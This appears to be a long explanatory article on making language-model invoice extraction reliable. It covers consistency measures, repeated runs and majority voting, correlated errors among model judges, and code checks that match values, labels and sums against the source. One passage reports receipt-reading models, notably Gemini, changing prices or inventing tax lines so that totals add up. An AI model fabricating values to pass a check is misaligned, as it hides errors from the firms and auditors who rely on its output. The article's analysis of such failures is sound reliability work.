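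Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured repeatability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. If a model succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its attempts at task $t$, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

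$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task gets a consistency score of 1 if the model succeeds on all five attempts and 0.36 if it succeeds on four. Failing all five also scores 1, so a model that always fails counts as perfectly consistent.

This was one of twelve measures. Others tested how well models handled reworded instructions and failing tools, and whether a model's stated confidence predicted its success. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved far less than accuracy, rising moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In customer service, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall.

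Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Their evidence comes from two benchmarks, one very small, and a language model judged the violations. Newer models may also be more consistent. On Kelly and colleagues' elementary prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra almost always repeated a correct answer, but those prompts are much simpler than a long exchange with a customer.

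*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) tested whether removing randomness helps agents that carry out computer tasks by clicking and typing. One agent, based on GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers then ran three open models at temperature 0 and fixed the order of additions in the models' calculations. For two of the models, the share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose by about five percentage points. For the third, a Qwen model, it fell from 22.2% to 16.6%, which can happen when a model's top-scoring choice is a bad one.

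### Whether people make fewer errors

People also misread invoices, so the fair comparison is with a clerk's error rate, but good figures for that are hard to find. The closest come from Trustmi, which sells software for catching payment errors. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the company analysed $240 billion in payments over one year and found errors in $1 of every $48. Duplicate invoices and payments made up about half of the affected value. Data-entry mistakes made up 20%, or about 0.4% of the value of all the payments analysed.

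Trustmi's figure can't be compared with the similar-looking 0.5% in the example above, because it is a share of money and the example uses a share of fields. It includes only errors that Trustmi's own product caught, and it doesn't separate mistakes by people from mistakes by software. Trustmi also benefits if customers think errors are common. The figures do suggest that large firms with approval procedures and automatic matching still make many mistakes, so the workflow that an automated one replaces isn't perfect.

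A model could therefore make fewer errors than a clerk and still cost more. Suppose a clerk gets 400 of 10,000 invoices wrong and the clerk or a colleague later notices half of the errors, leaving 200. If a model gets only 250 wrong but the firm's software catches 10% of those, 225 remain. A clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years may question a bill that exactly matches last month's. The same model may also process every supplier's invoices, so one weakness can affect them all, while different clerks tend to make different mistakes.

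These disadvantages aren't inherent in automation, because a firm can have people review a sample of outputs or can hold unusual payments for approval. Errors can also be easier to detect in tasks with one right answer. Anyone can see that 1840.00 is not the amount printed beside "Total due", while two editors may disagree about whether a summary is good.

A clear criterion can also prevent errors. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their instructions to state exactly what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. The researchers took the details from the programs that graded the tasks, so a firm would first have to define its own criterion just as precisely.

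### Having a rule without having the answer

A correctness criterion makes errors easy to detect only if the firm can apply it while the workflow is running. For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 3,233 takes a while, but anyone can check 53 × 61 in a few seconds. To check whether a model has read the total due correctly, however, someone has to find the amount printed beside "Total due" on the page, which is the task the firm gave to the model.

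Saved answers make errors easy to detect in a benchmark, but errors are harder to detect in live use because a new invoice doesn't come with a saved answer.

Sometimes the right answer is available without a language model. The contract values that the model got wrong at the Department of Veterans Affairs were already in a public database, USASpending, so the script didn't need to extract them. In other tasks, the code that applies the rule also solves the problem. For example, a few lines of code can find the sixth word of a sentence correctly every time.

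The invoice falls between these cases. The firm needs a model because its code can't read every supplier's layout, but the code can test whether an output fits other things the firm knows. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but a wrong value can still pass. The round trips that Laban and colleagues used also work without an answer key, but they require a task that the model can undo, and nobody can rebuild an invoice from five fields.

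Ideally, the software would check the total against the price on the firm's own order, but it can't look up the order because this invoice has no purchase-order number. If the model returns "not stated", the software can hold the payment until somebody finds the number. If the model invents the number 4471, the software may find no match and raise an alarm, or it may find a different order and check the total against the wrong price.

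## Repeating a task and voting on the answers

If a model misreads the invoice on some runs but not on others, running it several times will probably produce the right total at least once. The firm then has to choose from a list of answers, perhaps 1480.00 three times and 1840.00 twice. It can ask a judge about each answer or take the most common one. Either method can make random errors very rare but does little about an error that the model or the judge makes every time.

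### Getting at least one right answer

Rautenberg and Schippkus define a fixed-input task by an input $A$, a function $B$ that turns the input into a prompt, a function $C$ that extracts the part of the output to check, and the required value $c_0$. If the task is to find the total due on an invoice, $A$ is the invoice text, $B$ adds the instructions, $C$ extracts the amount without its formatting, and $c_0$ is 1480.00. An output $X$ is correct if $C(X)=c_0$, which happens with probability $p$ on each run.

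Each run starts in a fresh context window, so no earlier answer can influence it, and the runs count as independent draws. The probability that all $N$ of them are wrong is then

$$(1-p)^N$$

Rautenberg and Schippkus call this the Repetition Lemma. In their task B, the model must return the seventh word of "Information about the new project was sent to all staff members." Qwen3-4B returned the right word, "sent", in 33% of 10,000 runs. The chance that all ten of ten runs miss it is $0.67^{10}$, or 1.8%, and with twenty runs it is about 0.03%.

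Independence is a reasonable assumption here, since the software draws new tokens on every run. But $p$ has to be the success rate on one particular document. Suppose a model always reads 99% of invoices perfectly and always misreads the other 1%. Ten runs on the same invoice will then all fail for 1% of invoices, but using the model's average success rate of 99% as $p$ in the lemma gives a probability of practically zero.

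Real tasks show the same gap. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B solved maths problems from a standard benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one for 96% of problems. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that as the number of runs grows, the share of tasks with at least one right answer approaches the share for which $p$ is above zero.

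### Choosing an answer with a judge

Repetition alone doesn't improve the answer the firm uses. If the firm picks one of the ten answers to task B at random, it gets the right word 33% of the time, the same as with a single run.

Rautenberg and Schippkus therefore send each answer to a judge, which accepts or rejects it. The judge has a true-positive rate $q^{++}$, the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and a false-positive rate $q^{-+}$, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If it accepts several answers, the pipeline picks one of them at random. With rates of 0.75 and 0.25 on task B, the probability that the selected answer is wrong is

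$$\frac{0.67\times0.25}{0.33\times0.75+0.67\times0.25}\approx 40\%$$

To improve on this, they question the judge $K$ more times about every answer it has accepted, and keep the answer only if a majority of the new votes are positive. If the votes are independent, the probability that a wrong answer wins the majority is

$$Q^{-+}(K)=\sum_{i=(K+1)/2}^{K}\binom{K}{i}(q^{-+})^i(1-q^{-+})^{K-i}$$

for odd $K$, and the same sum with $q^{++}$ gives the probability $Q^{++}(K)$ that a correct answer wins it. Each run now produces an accepted wrong answer with probability $W=(1-p)\,q^{-+}Q^{-+}(K)$ and an accepted right one with probability $R=p\,q^{++}Q^{++}(K)$, so the probability of selecting a wrong answer becomes

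$$\frac{W}{W+R}$$

With 17 further votes, a wrong answer wins a majority 1.2% of the time and a correct one 98.8% of the time. This reduces the probability of selecting a wrong answer from 40% to 0.8%. More votes reduce it further, at least exponentially in $K$, if a single vote accepts wrong answers less than half the time.

Finding one word this way takes about 91 calls. Ten runs need ten first judgements, about four answers pass on average, and each of those needs 17 votes.

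### What the experiment could confirm

Rautenberg and Schippkus tested these formulas on three word-finding tasks with Qwen3-4B, which had success rates of 46%, 33% and 59%. They then ran the whole pipeline 10,000 times. The measured rates fell with more runs and more votes exactly as the formulas predict.

The judge in this experiment was a program, not a language model. It knew the right label for each answer and flipped it with a probability of 25%, independently every time. The votes were therefore independent by construction, so the close match confirms the arithmetic of the voting formula but doesn't show whether a real judge's votes are independent, which is the assumption that matters most for the 0.8%.

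The 67% failure rate on task B combines wrong words with abstentions, and the paper doesn't give the share of each. The prompt included a warning that distractors might obscure the word and an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model was unsure or too confused. Under the correctness criterion, that reply counted as a hallucination, just as a wrong word did. But nobody would mistake "I don't know" for the seventh word, and one line of code could remove such replies before they reached the judge.

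### Why a low failure rate can be misleading

In Rautenberg and Schippkus's terms, the pipeline fails if the judge accepts none of the $N$ answers. The probability of this is

$$\bigl(1-(p\,q^{++}+(1-p)\,q^{-+})\bigr)^N$$

Accepting a wrong answer does not count as a failure in this formula, so a more lenient judge lowers the failure rate. To see the effect, we can use a formula from Iyengar. If each run yields an accepted and correct answer with probability $a$, and an accepted answer of any kind with probability $s$, the pipeline returns a correct answer with probability

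$$\frac{a}{s}\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)$$

For task B with ten runs, the results are:

| Judge | Returns the right word | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 98.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Accepts everything | 33.0% | 67.0% | 0% |
| Rates of 0.75 and 0.25, one judgement | 59.4% | 40.2% | 0.5% |
| Same rates, 17 further votes | 93.3% | 0.8% | 5.9% |

Failure here means that the pipeline returns nothing, so a judge that accepts every answer has the lowest failure rate, even though it gives the worst results. Further votes make the selection much more accurate, but they also raise the share of cases in which the pipeline returns nothing from 0.5% to 5.9%. The paper's failure formula leaves out this increase because it covers only the first judgement. For the payment program, returning nothing is much better than returning a wrong answer, because somebody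 can then look at the invoice.

Repetition can make matters worse on a document that the model always misreads. Suppose $p=0$ for one invoice and the judge accepts wrong answers 25% of the time. With a single run, the judge stops the payment in 75% of cases. With ten runs, it rejects every answer in only $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, of cases. The reported failure rate therefore falls from 75% to 6%, but the firm pays the wrong amount in the other 94% of cases.

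*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes this problem in programming tasks, where a set of automatic tests acts as the judge. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, on which a faulty program is more likely to pass the tests. If accepting a faulty program does damage, attempts beyond some optimal number do more harm than good.

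Rautenberg and Schippkus also consider a perfect judge, for which $q^{++}=1$ and $q^{-+}=0$. They say judges are often perfect in practice on simple questions, such as whether $X$ is exactly $c_0$ when $c_0$ is a single word. A model given both words will rarely compare them wrongly, but $c_0$ is the right answer, which the firm doesn't have. A judge given only the invoice and the answer 1840.00 may confuse the same two amounts that the model confused.

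### When every vote repeats the same mistake

The voting formula assigns one false-positive rate to all wrong answers, but some are more convincing than others. On task B, a judge would probably accept "was", the word directly before the right one, more often than "Information", the first word of the sentence.

Suppose that one wrong answer in five always fools the judge and that the rest do so 6.25% of the time. The average is still $0.2\times1+0.8\times0.0625=0.25$, so a test of single judgements would find the same rate as before. After 17 further votes, almost none of the less convincing answers survive, but all of the convincing ones do. The probability of selecting a wrong answer is then

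$$\frac{0.67\times0.2}{0.33\times0.75\times0.988+0.67\times0.2}\approx 35\%$$

instead of 0.8%, and a thousand votes would leave it at 35%. Asking each question in a fresh window, as Rautenberg and Schippkus require, doesn't change this. It prevents one vote from influencing the next, but every vote still concerns the same convincing answer.

Iyengar proves the general result. As the number of votes grows, the share of wrong answers that win a majority approaches the share that fool a single vote more than half the time. Correct answers follow the same rule, so voting can help or hurt. Let $F_k$ be the probability that a majority of $k$ votes accepts a wrong answer, and $T_k$ the probability that it accepts a correct one. With many runs of the same task, $k$ votes lead to worse selections than one vote if

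$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

To measure this, Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On a set of maths problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Increasing the number of votes from one to nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The share of problems that ended with a correct selection hardly changed.

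On difficult science questions, however, nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. They raised the share of correct selections by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64. Whether extra votes are worth paying for therefore depends on the task. Judging a maths solution is much harder than finding a labelled amount, so a judge for invoices should accept far fewer than half of the wrong answers.

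### Nine judges from seven developers

Using different models as judges may not solve this, even though each developer trains its models differently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a judge does when it checks an answer against a source. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

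Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors coincided, using a correlation that is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between pairs of judges, a panel of $k$ judges contains as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to 2.18 votes. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would amount to fewer than 2.6.

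The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. With independent judges of the same individual accuracy, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

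Some of these answers may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. All nine judges contradicted the human majority on 51 pairs, but on 22 of those, fewer than half of the annotators chose the "majority" answer. Invoice totals are much less debatable, but the panel still amounted to only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity is not the main explanation. All the tasks required a choice between two or three fixed options, and models may share fewer errors when they can return any number on a page.

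Questioning one model repeatedly, as Rautenberg and Schippkus suggest, provides less variety than Kohli's panel. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same judge several times, at a temperature of 0.7, which of two responses was better. On a benchmark with deliberately misleading examples, the correlation between a judge's errors was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. By Kohli's formula, 17 votes from a MiniMax judge would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes, and 17 from a Qwen3 judge to barely more than one.

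The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Voting shouldn't be expected to fix a model that starts out worse than a coin toss, but Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for the better judges. On this benchmark, predictions of the juries' accuracy that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that included the correlation.

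Even a different kind of checker can make the same mistakes as language-model judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares these judges with decision models, a cheaper type of grader. On the 84 items where one decision model was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong grade in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected rate, based on how often they give those grades in general, was 50.3%.

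### A million moves without an error

The most impressive result for voting comes from a task that meets the conditions for voting unusually well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575.

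A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of finishing. MAKER, the system that did finish, calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next prompt. The prompt omits the rest of the history, so a long record of earlier moves can't interfere with the model's answer.

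For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is ahead of every other by $k$ votes. No judge is involved. Suppose the right answer has probability $p$ on each call and a single wrong answer takes all the rest, which is the worst case. The odds against the right answer on one call are $r=(1-p)/p$, and it wins the race with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+r^k}$$

and if all $s$ moves have the same $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability

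$$(1+r^k)^{-s}$$

At one error per 1,000 calls, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the million moves, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. A less accurate model needs a longer lead. For a 95% chance of success on the full task, the formula gives:

| Error rate per call | Required lead in votes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 1% | 4 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 40% | 42 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so at the lowest error rates a task a thousand times longer would need only one or two more votes per move. At an error rate of 50% or more, no lead is large enough in the worst case. Asking for several moves in each call would quickly become expensive, because two answers count as the same vote only if the whole sequence matches, and longer sequences match less often.

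MAKER also discards suspicious replies before they count as votes. The software rejects any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again. Error rates were on the order of 1 in 1,000 for shorter replies but about 1 in 10 for those longer than roughly 700 tokens. In one of the long replies, the model misapplied a rule early on and then repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

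Many developers use a program to repair malformed replies instead of discarding them. When Meyerson and colleagues compared the two approaches, discarding had little effect on the average error rate but clearly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. These shared errors are the most dangerous to a vote. A firm processing invoices could likewise rerun the task whenever a reply has a stray comma or a missing field.

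### What MAKER cost and what it needed

Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by measuring error rates on a sample of moves. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, was accurate enough that using it was much cheaper overall. GPT-4.1 mini solved the full puzzle when the answer for each move needed a lead of three votes, which took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. *Ingest*, a third party's notes on the paper, gives the cost as about $3,500, or roughly a tenth of a cent per call.

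The errors were close to random. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. If it had always failed on the same moves, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced about ten repeated errors.

Voting came closer to failing on move 10,241, which needed 18 votes, far more than any other move in the full run. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, but some replies reversed one peg's list. They treated the bottom disc, number 14, as the top one and moved disc 13 onto it, although the small disc 2 was in the way. This is a contextual hallucination, since the position was in the prompt.

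The sample replies also suggest that some luck helped the vote. Two of them made the same illegal move but wrote disc 13 at different ends of the list, so they counted as different answers instead of two votes for the same wrong one. But the right answer's lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples afterwards.

MAKER also depended on people, who had already divided the task into single moves and supplied a strategy that determines each one. Cognizant's own summary of the research, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". The researchers could also calculate the right answer to every move in advance, which let them measure error rates cheaply before they paid for the full run. A firm can measure its error rate this way only on invoices that somebody has already labelled.

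### A short puzzle that voting can't solve

The formula for a million moves assumes that no move is much harder than the others. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of $n$ coloured pieces must swap places along a line. The solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, so even 13 pieces on each side need only 195. The prompt again supplied the strategy, and the model made one move per call.

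OpenAI's o4-mini could not get reliably past 11 pieces a side this way. It was almost never wrong on most moves, but from 12 pieces a side it erred more than half the time on a few. Voting makes an error on such a move more likely, because the wrong answer tends to get more votes and becomes more certain to win as the required lead grows. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to 12 discs.

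Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model look ahead when its answers disagree. If several answers to the same prompt all agree, their system accepts the move. Otherwise, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and the system chooses the current move by a vote among these longer sequences. A bad move often leads to an obvious problem soon afterward, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with up to 13 pieces a side. The system still accepts a wrong answer if all the initial votes agree on it.

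The hard moves also differed considerably between models, so combining models might help more here than in Kohli's tests. The two results are compatible, since the judges in Kohli's panel shared errors about the meaning of sentences, while the difficult positions in a mechanical puzzle may depend on quirks of each model. Neither task is similar enough to reading invoices to show how much a second model would help the firm.

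### Voting on the fields of an invoice

For short values such as the five fields, the firm can vote on the answers directly, as MAKER does, and doesn't need a judge. How much it gains depends on whether errors are spread over all the invoices or concentrated on a few. Suppose the model gets the total wrong 10% of the time on average, and that the only wrong answer is the previous balance. The firm could run each invoice until one answer leads by three votes, or run it three times and hold the payment unless all three answers agree:

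| | Every invoice has a 10% chance of an error on each run | One invoice in ten is wrong on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong totals from a single run | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong totals with a lead of three votes | 0.14% | 10% |
| Average number of runs for that lead | 3.7 | 3 |
| Wrong totals when three runs must agree | 0.1% | 10% |
| Payments held because the runs disagree | 27% | 0% |

In the first case, voting removes nearly all the errors for less than four times the price of a single run. In the second case, it removes none, and the unanimous answers make the wrong totals look more trustworthy.

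Actual models are somewhere in between. On the elementary prompts that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from prompts on which a model failed all six attempts. Errors caused by learned knowledge are likely to repeat like this. A model that returns 30 days for the supplier with 45-day terms will tend to do so on most runs, so voting will not correct the error.

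The firm can find out which case applies by running a few hundred labelled invoices several times each and checking whether the wrong answers change between runs. Iyengar tested a planning method that uses this kind of sample to choose how many answers to generate and how many judgements to request. On new tasks, its best versions came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always asking for nine judgements, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

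If most of the errors are consistent, varying the input may help more than adding runs. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that a quirk of one wording doesn't affect every vote. The firm could also change the order of the fields it asks for, or send the page as an image on one run and as text on another. An image would help if the conversion to text had dropped the line with the total, because every run on the text would then lack that line.

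## Checking answers against the source in ordinary code

If a model returns the previous balance as the total due on every run, further runs won't reveal the mistake, but a few lines of ordinary code can. The code only has to test whether the page supports the returned total, which doesn't require having the correct one.

Some of these tests need more than the five fields. Suppose the invoice is dated 16 May, is due on 30 June, and lists new charges of €1,254.24 before VAT and €225.76 in VAT. The firm also asks the model for these four values.

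### The invoice, check by check

The software first searches the invoice text for each value. It can't require an identical string, because the model may return "1480.00" where the page has "€1,480.00" or "1.480,00". *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, gives a rule that treats all three as equal. The rule strips currency signs, takes the last comma or point as the decimal separator if one or two digits follow it, and allows a difference of half a cent.

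The safe amount of tolerance depends on the field. The same study's rule for dates ignores the order of day and month, so 3/4/2020 matches 4/3/2020, which could move a payment by a month. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to collect measurements from papers on solar cells, and its software deletes any number it can't find in the source paper. It accepts "21%" as evidence for an efficiency of 21.3% because researchers often round, but an invoice total has to match to the cent.

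Searching the source text for each extracted value catches most invented values, such as an order number of 4471 that appears nowhere in the document. It misses the error when a model returns the previous balance instead of the amount requested, because €1,840.00 is on the page. It also misses invented payment terms of 30 days, because the number 30 appears in the due date, 30 June.

The software therefore also checks the label beside each match. The amount 1840.00 is next to "Previous balance", so the software rejects it as the total due. This check needs a list of the labels suppliers use, such as "Amount payable", and a text conversion that keeps each label next to its amount.

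A plain text match can miss many wrong values. Jin and colleagues had two small models extract fields from invoices and advertising orders. Depending on the model and the documents, between 85% and 98% of the returned values appeared on the page, but only 52% to 64% were right. At least a third of all values were on the page but wrong. Some of these errors may be harmless, since a company name with one extra word counted as wrong.

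A format check rejects a blank order number or a total without decimals, but nearly every wrong number has the right format. Comparing fields is more useful. The new charges and the VAT add up to €1,480.00, so a total of 1840.00 fails. VAT at 19% would be €238.31, but the invoice lists €225.76, so the "corrected" rate fails. The due date is 45 days after the invoice date, so a 30-day payment term fails too.

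| Wrong output | Value on the page | Label beside it | Format | Fit with other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840.00 as the total due | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| 1408.00 as the total due | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| 30 as the payment terms | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| 19 as the VAT rate | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| 4471 as the order number | fails | fails | passes | nothing to compare |
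| Blank order number | nothing to find | nothing to find | fails | nothing to compare |
| "Not stated" for the payment terms | nothing to find | fails, because the label is on the page | passes | fails |

The arithmetic checks have to match how the supplier bills. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) links invoice fields by arithmetic, and its fields include the previous balance, gross total and amount due. The firm has already paid the previous balance, so a rule that added it to the new charges would calculate €3,320.00 and reject the correct total.

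Wrong amounts can also pass a sum check. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) reports that models reading receipts, particularly Gemini, sometimes changed an item's price or invented a tax line to make the items add up to the total. Every amount in a sum therefore has to pass the text match as well.

If every check passes, the software accepts the invoice. If the reply has the wrong format, the software can run the task again. If a label or sum check fails, it should try at most one fresh run before sending the invoice to a person. Retrying until everything passes would select for wrong answers that happen to satisfy the checks, and telling the model that its sum is wrong could lead it to alter an amount until the sum works.

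### Asking for a quotation with every value

The label check is easier if the model has to quote the line it read for each value. For the total due, it would return 1480.00 and the quotation "Total due €1,480.00". The code then checks that the quotation is on the invoice and contains both the value and a suitable label. If the model returns 1840.00, the check fails whether it quotes "Previous balance €1,840.00", which has the wrong label, or invents "Total due €1,840.00", which isn't on the invoice.

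Most current models can copy text exactly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Eleven attached a genuine quotation to at least 90% of their claims. But the prompt has to demand exact copying. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), which tested just ten interviews, the instructions asked for parents' own words without saying that quotations must be exact, and only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the transcript.

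A genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start. The missing evidence was often elsewhere in the guidelines, and adding it raised Claude Opus 5's share of supported claims to 85.1%. The gap between quoted and supported claims should be much smaller for an invoice, where one short line can support a whole value.

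Code should compare answers against the source, because models can miss obvious mismatches. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect that a legal citation points to the wrong page. When GPT-5 accepted a difficult wrong citation for a passage that included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time, which a text search would have caught.

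Some systems return a location on the page instead of a quotation, and the locations are less reliable than the extracted values. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 artificial documents designed to be hard. GPT-6 Astra, working as a coding agent, had an F1 of 96.3% for values but 72.2% when the location also had to be right. For Claude Opus 5.5, the scores were 93.1% and 60.3%. The agents tended to cite text that appeared word for word in the document and to leave out evidence for values they had calculated. If the firm needs a due date that the invoice doesn't state, ordinary code can calculate it from two values that the model can quote.

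Searching for the location afterwards can also fail. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) found in *VERDICT* that a text search located nothing for 688 of 1,263 values in one currency field, because the model had rewritten what was on the page. For example, a model might return "EUR" for a printed "€". Asking the model for the original wording as well as the converted value avoids the problem.

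### What a guaranteed format ensures

Schema enforcement can guarantee that every value comes with a quotation field, but not that the quotation is genuine or the value correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between valid output and correct values in 21 models. On questions about text passages, GPT-5.4 returned validly formatted output 99.9% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were correct, and only 48.6% of its outputs were correct in every field. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American".

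When the researchers enforced the schema for three models reading meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to other software. Enforcement raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls by 15.5 points but its share of correct calls by only 5.5. Llama and Mistral models that already produced valid calls did not improve.

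Enforcement is still worth having, because the later checks can't run on output that doesn't parse.

### The claim of "zero hallucination"

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) includes such checks in a larger system called HALO. The researchers work for FlowX.AI, which sells software for building AI agents. In HALO, the model answers from approved documents within a fixed workflow, and software and a judge check the output. If the evidence is too weak, the system declines to answer or passes the case to a person. It logs every step and monitors error rates.

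For an extracted amount, HALO's worked example adds up four signals. An exact match in the source counts for 0.30, a suitable label for 0.40, a valid format for 0.15 and a plausible size for 0.15. The right total on the invoice would score 1.00. The previous balance would fail only the label test and score 0.60, while a total with two digits swapped would score 0.30. A firm that accepted anything above 0.50 would pay the previous balance. Making the label test compulsory would be safer, because passing the other three tests could not then make up for failing it.

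Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, the collection with human-marked hallucinations. It used exact and approximate matching and sum checks, and flagged responses with low scores. Here precision is the share of flags that were right, and recall is the share of hallucinated responses that the check flagged:

| Type of response | Precision | Recall | F1 |
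|---|---|---|---|
| Texts written from structured records | 65.4% | 95.2% | 77.6% |
| Summaries | 26.6% | 47.5% | 34.1% |
| Answers to questions | 20.7% | 91.2% | 33.8% |
| All | 41.5% | 84.2% | 55.6% |

The published figures for the first row imply that about 64% of the responses contained a hallucination and that the check flagged about 94% of them. Flagging every response would have produced an F1 of 78%, slightly higher than the check's, though the researchers consider the check's result strong. The scores were somewhat better at ranking responses. Rejecting the lower-scoring half of the responses raised the share without hallucinations from 65.1% to 76.0%. A judge ranked them much better than the matching did, and averaging the two scores didn't clearly improve on the judge alone.

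This test provides little evidence about invoices, since it left out the label check and used free text instead of fields. It doesn't establish a rate of zero, and Răduță and colleagues don't claim one. They use "zero hallucination" to mean that no error should reach the user unnoticed, and they concede that some will get through.

They estimate the share of errors that gets through by multiplying the layers' miss rates. Three checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 0.1%, but only if their misses are independent. The previous balance passes the text, format and size checks every time, so using all three is no better at catching that error than using one.

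Several kinds of error can pass even a complete set of checks. One is a value that has a plausible label but is used in the wrong role. *OCR or Not?* (2026) describes a model that read a delivery note and returned a quantity of 12 instead of 3. The 12 belonged to another row but was in the same quantity column, so it would have passed a text match and a check of the column heading.

Faulty text recognition is harder to notice, because the checks use the same faulty text as the model. If the conversion turns "45 days" into "15 days", the model copies the wrong number, and both the text and the label match. The due date reveals the error on this invoice, but many invoices don't include a due date. HALO sends pages with a low recognition score to a stronger model that reads the image.

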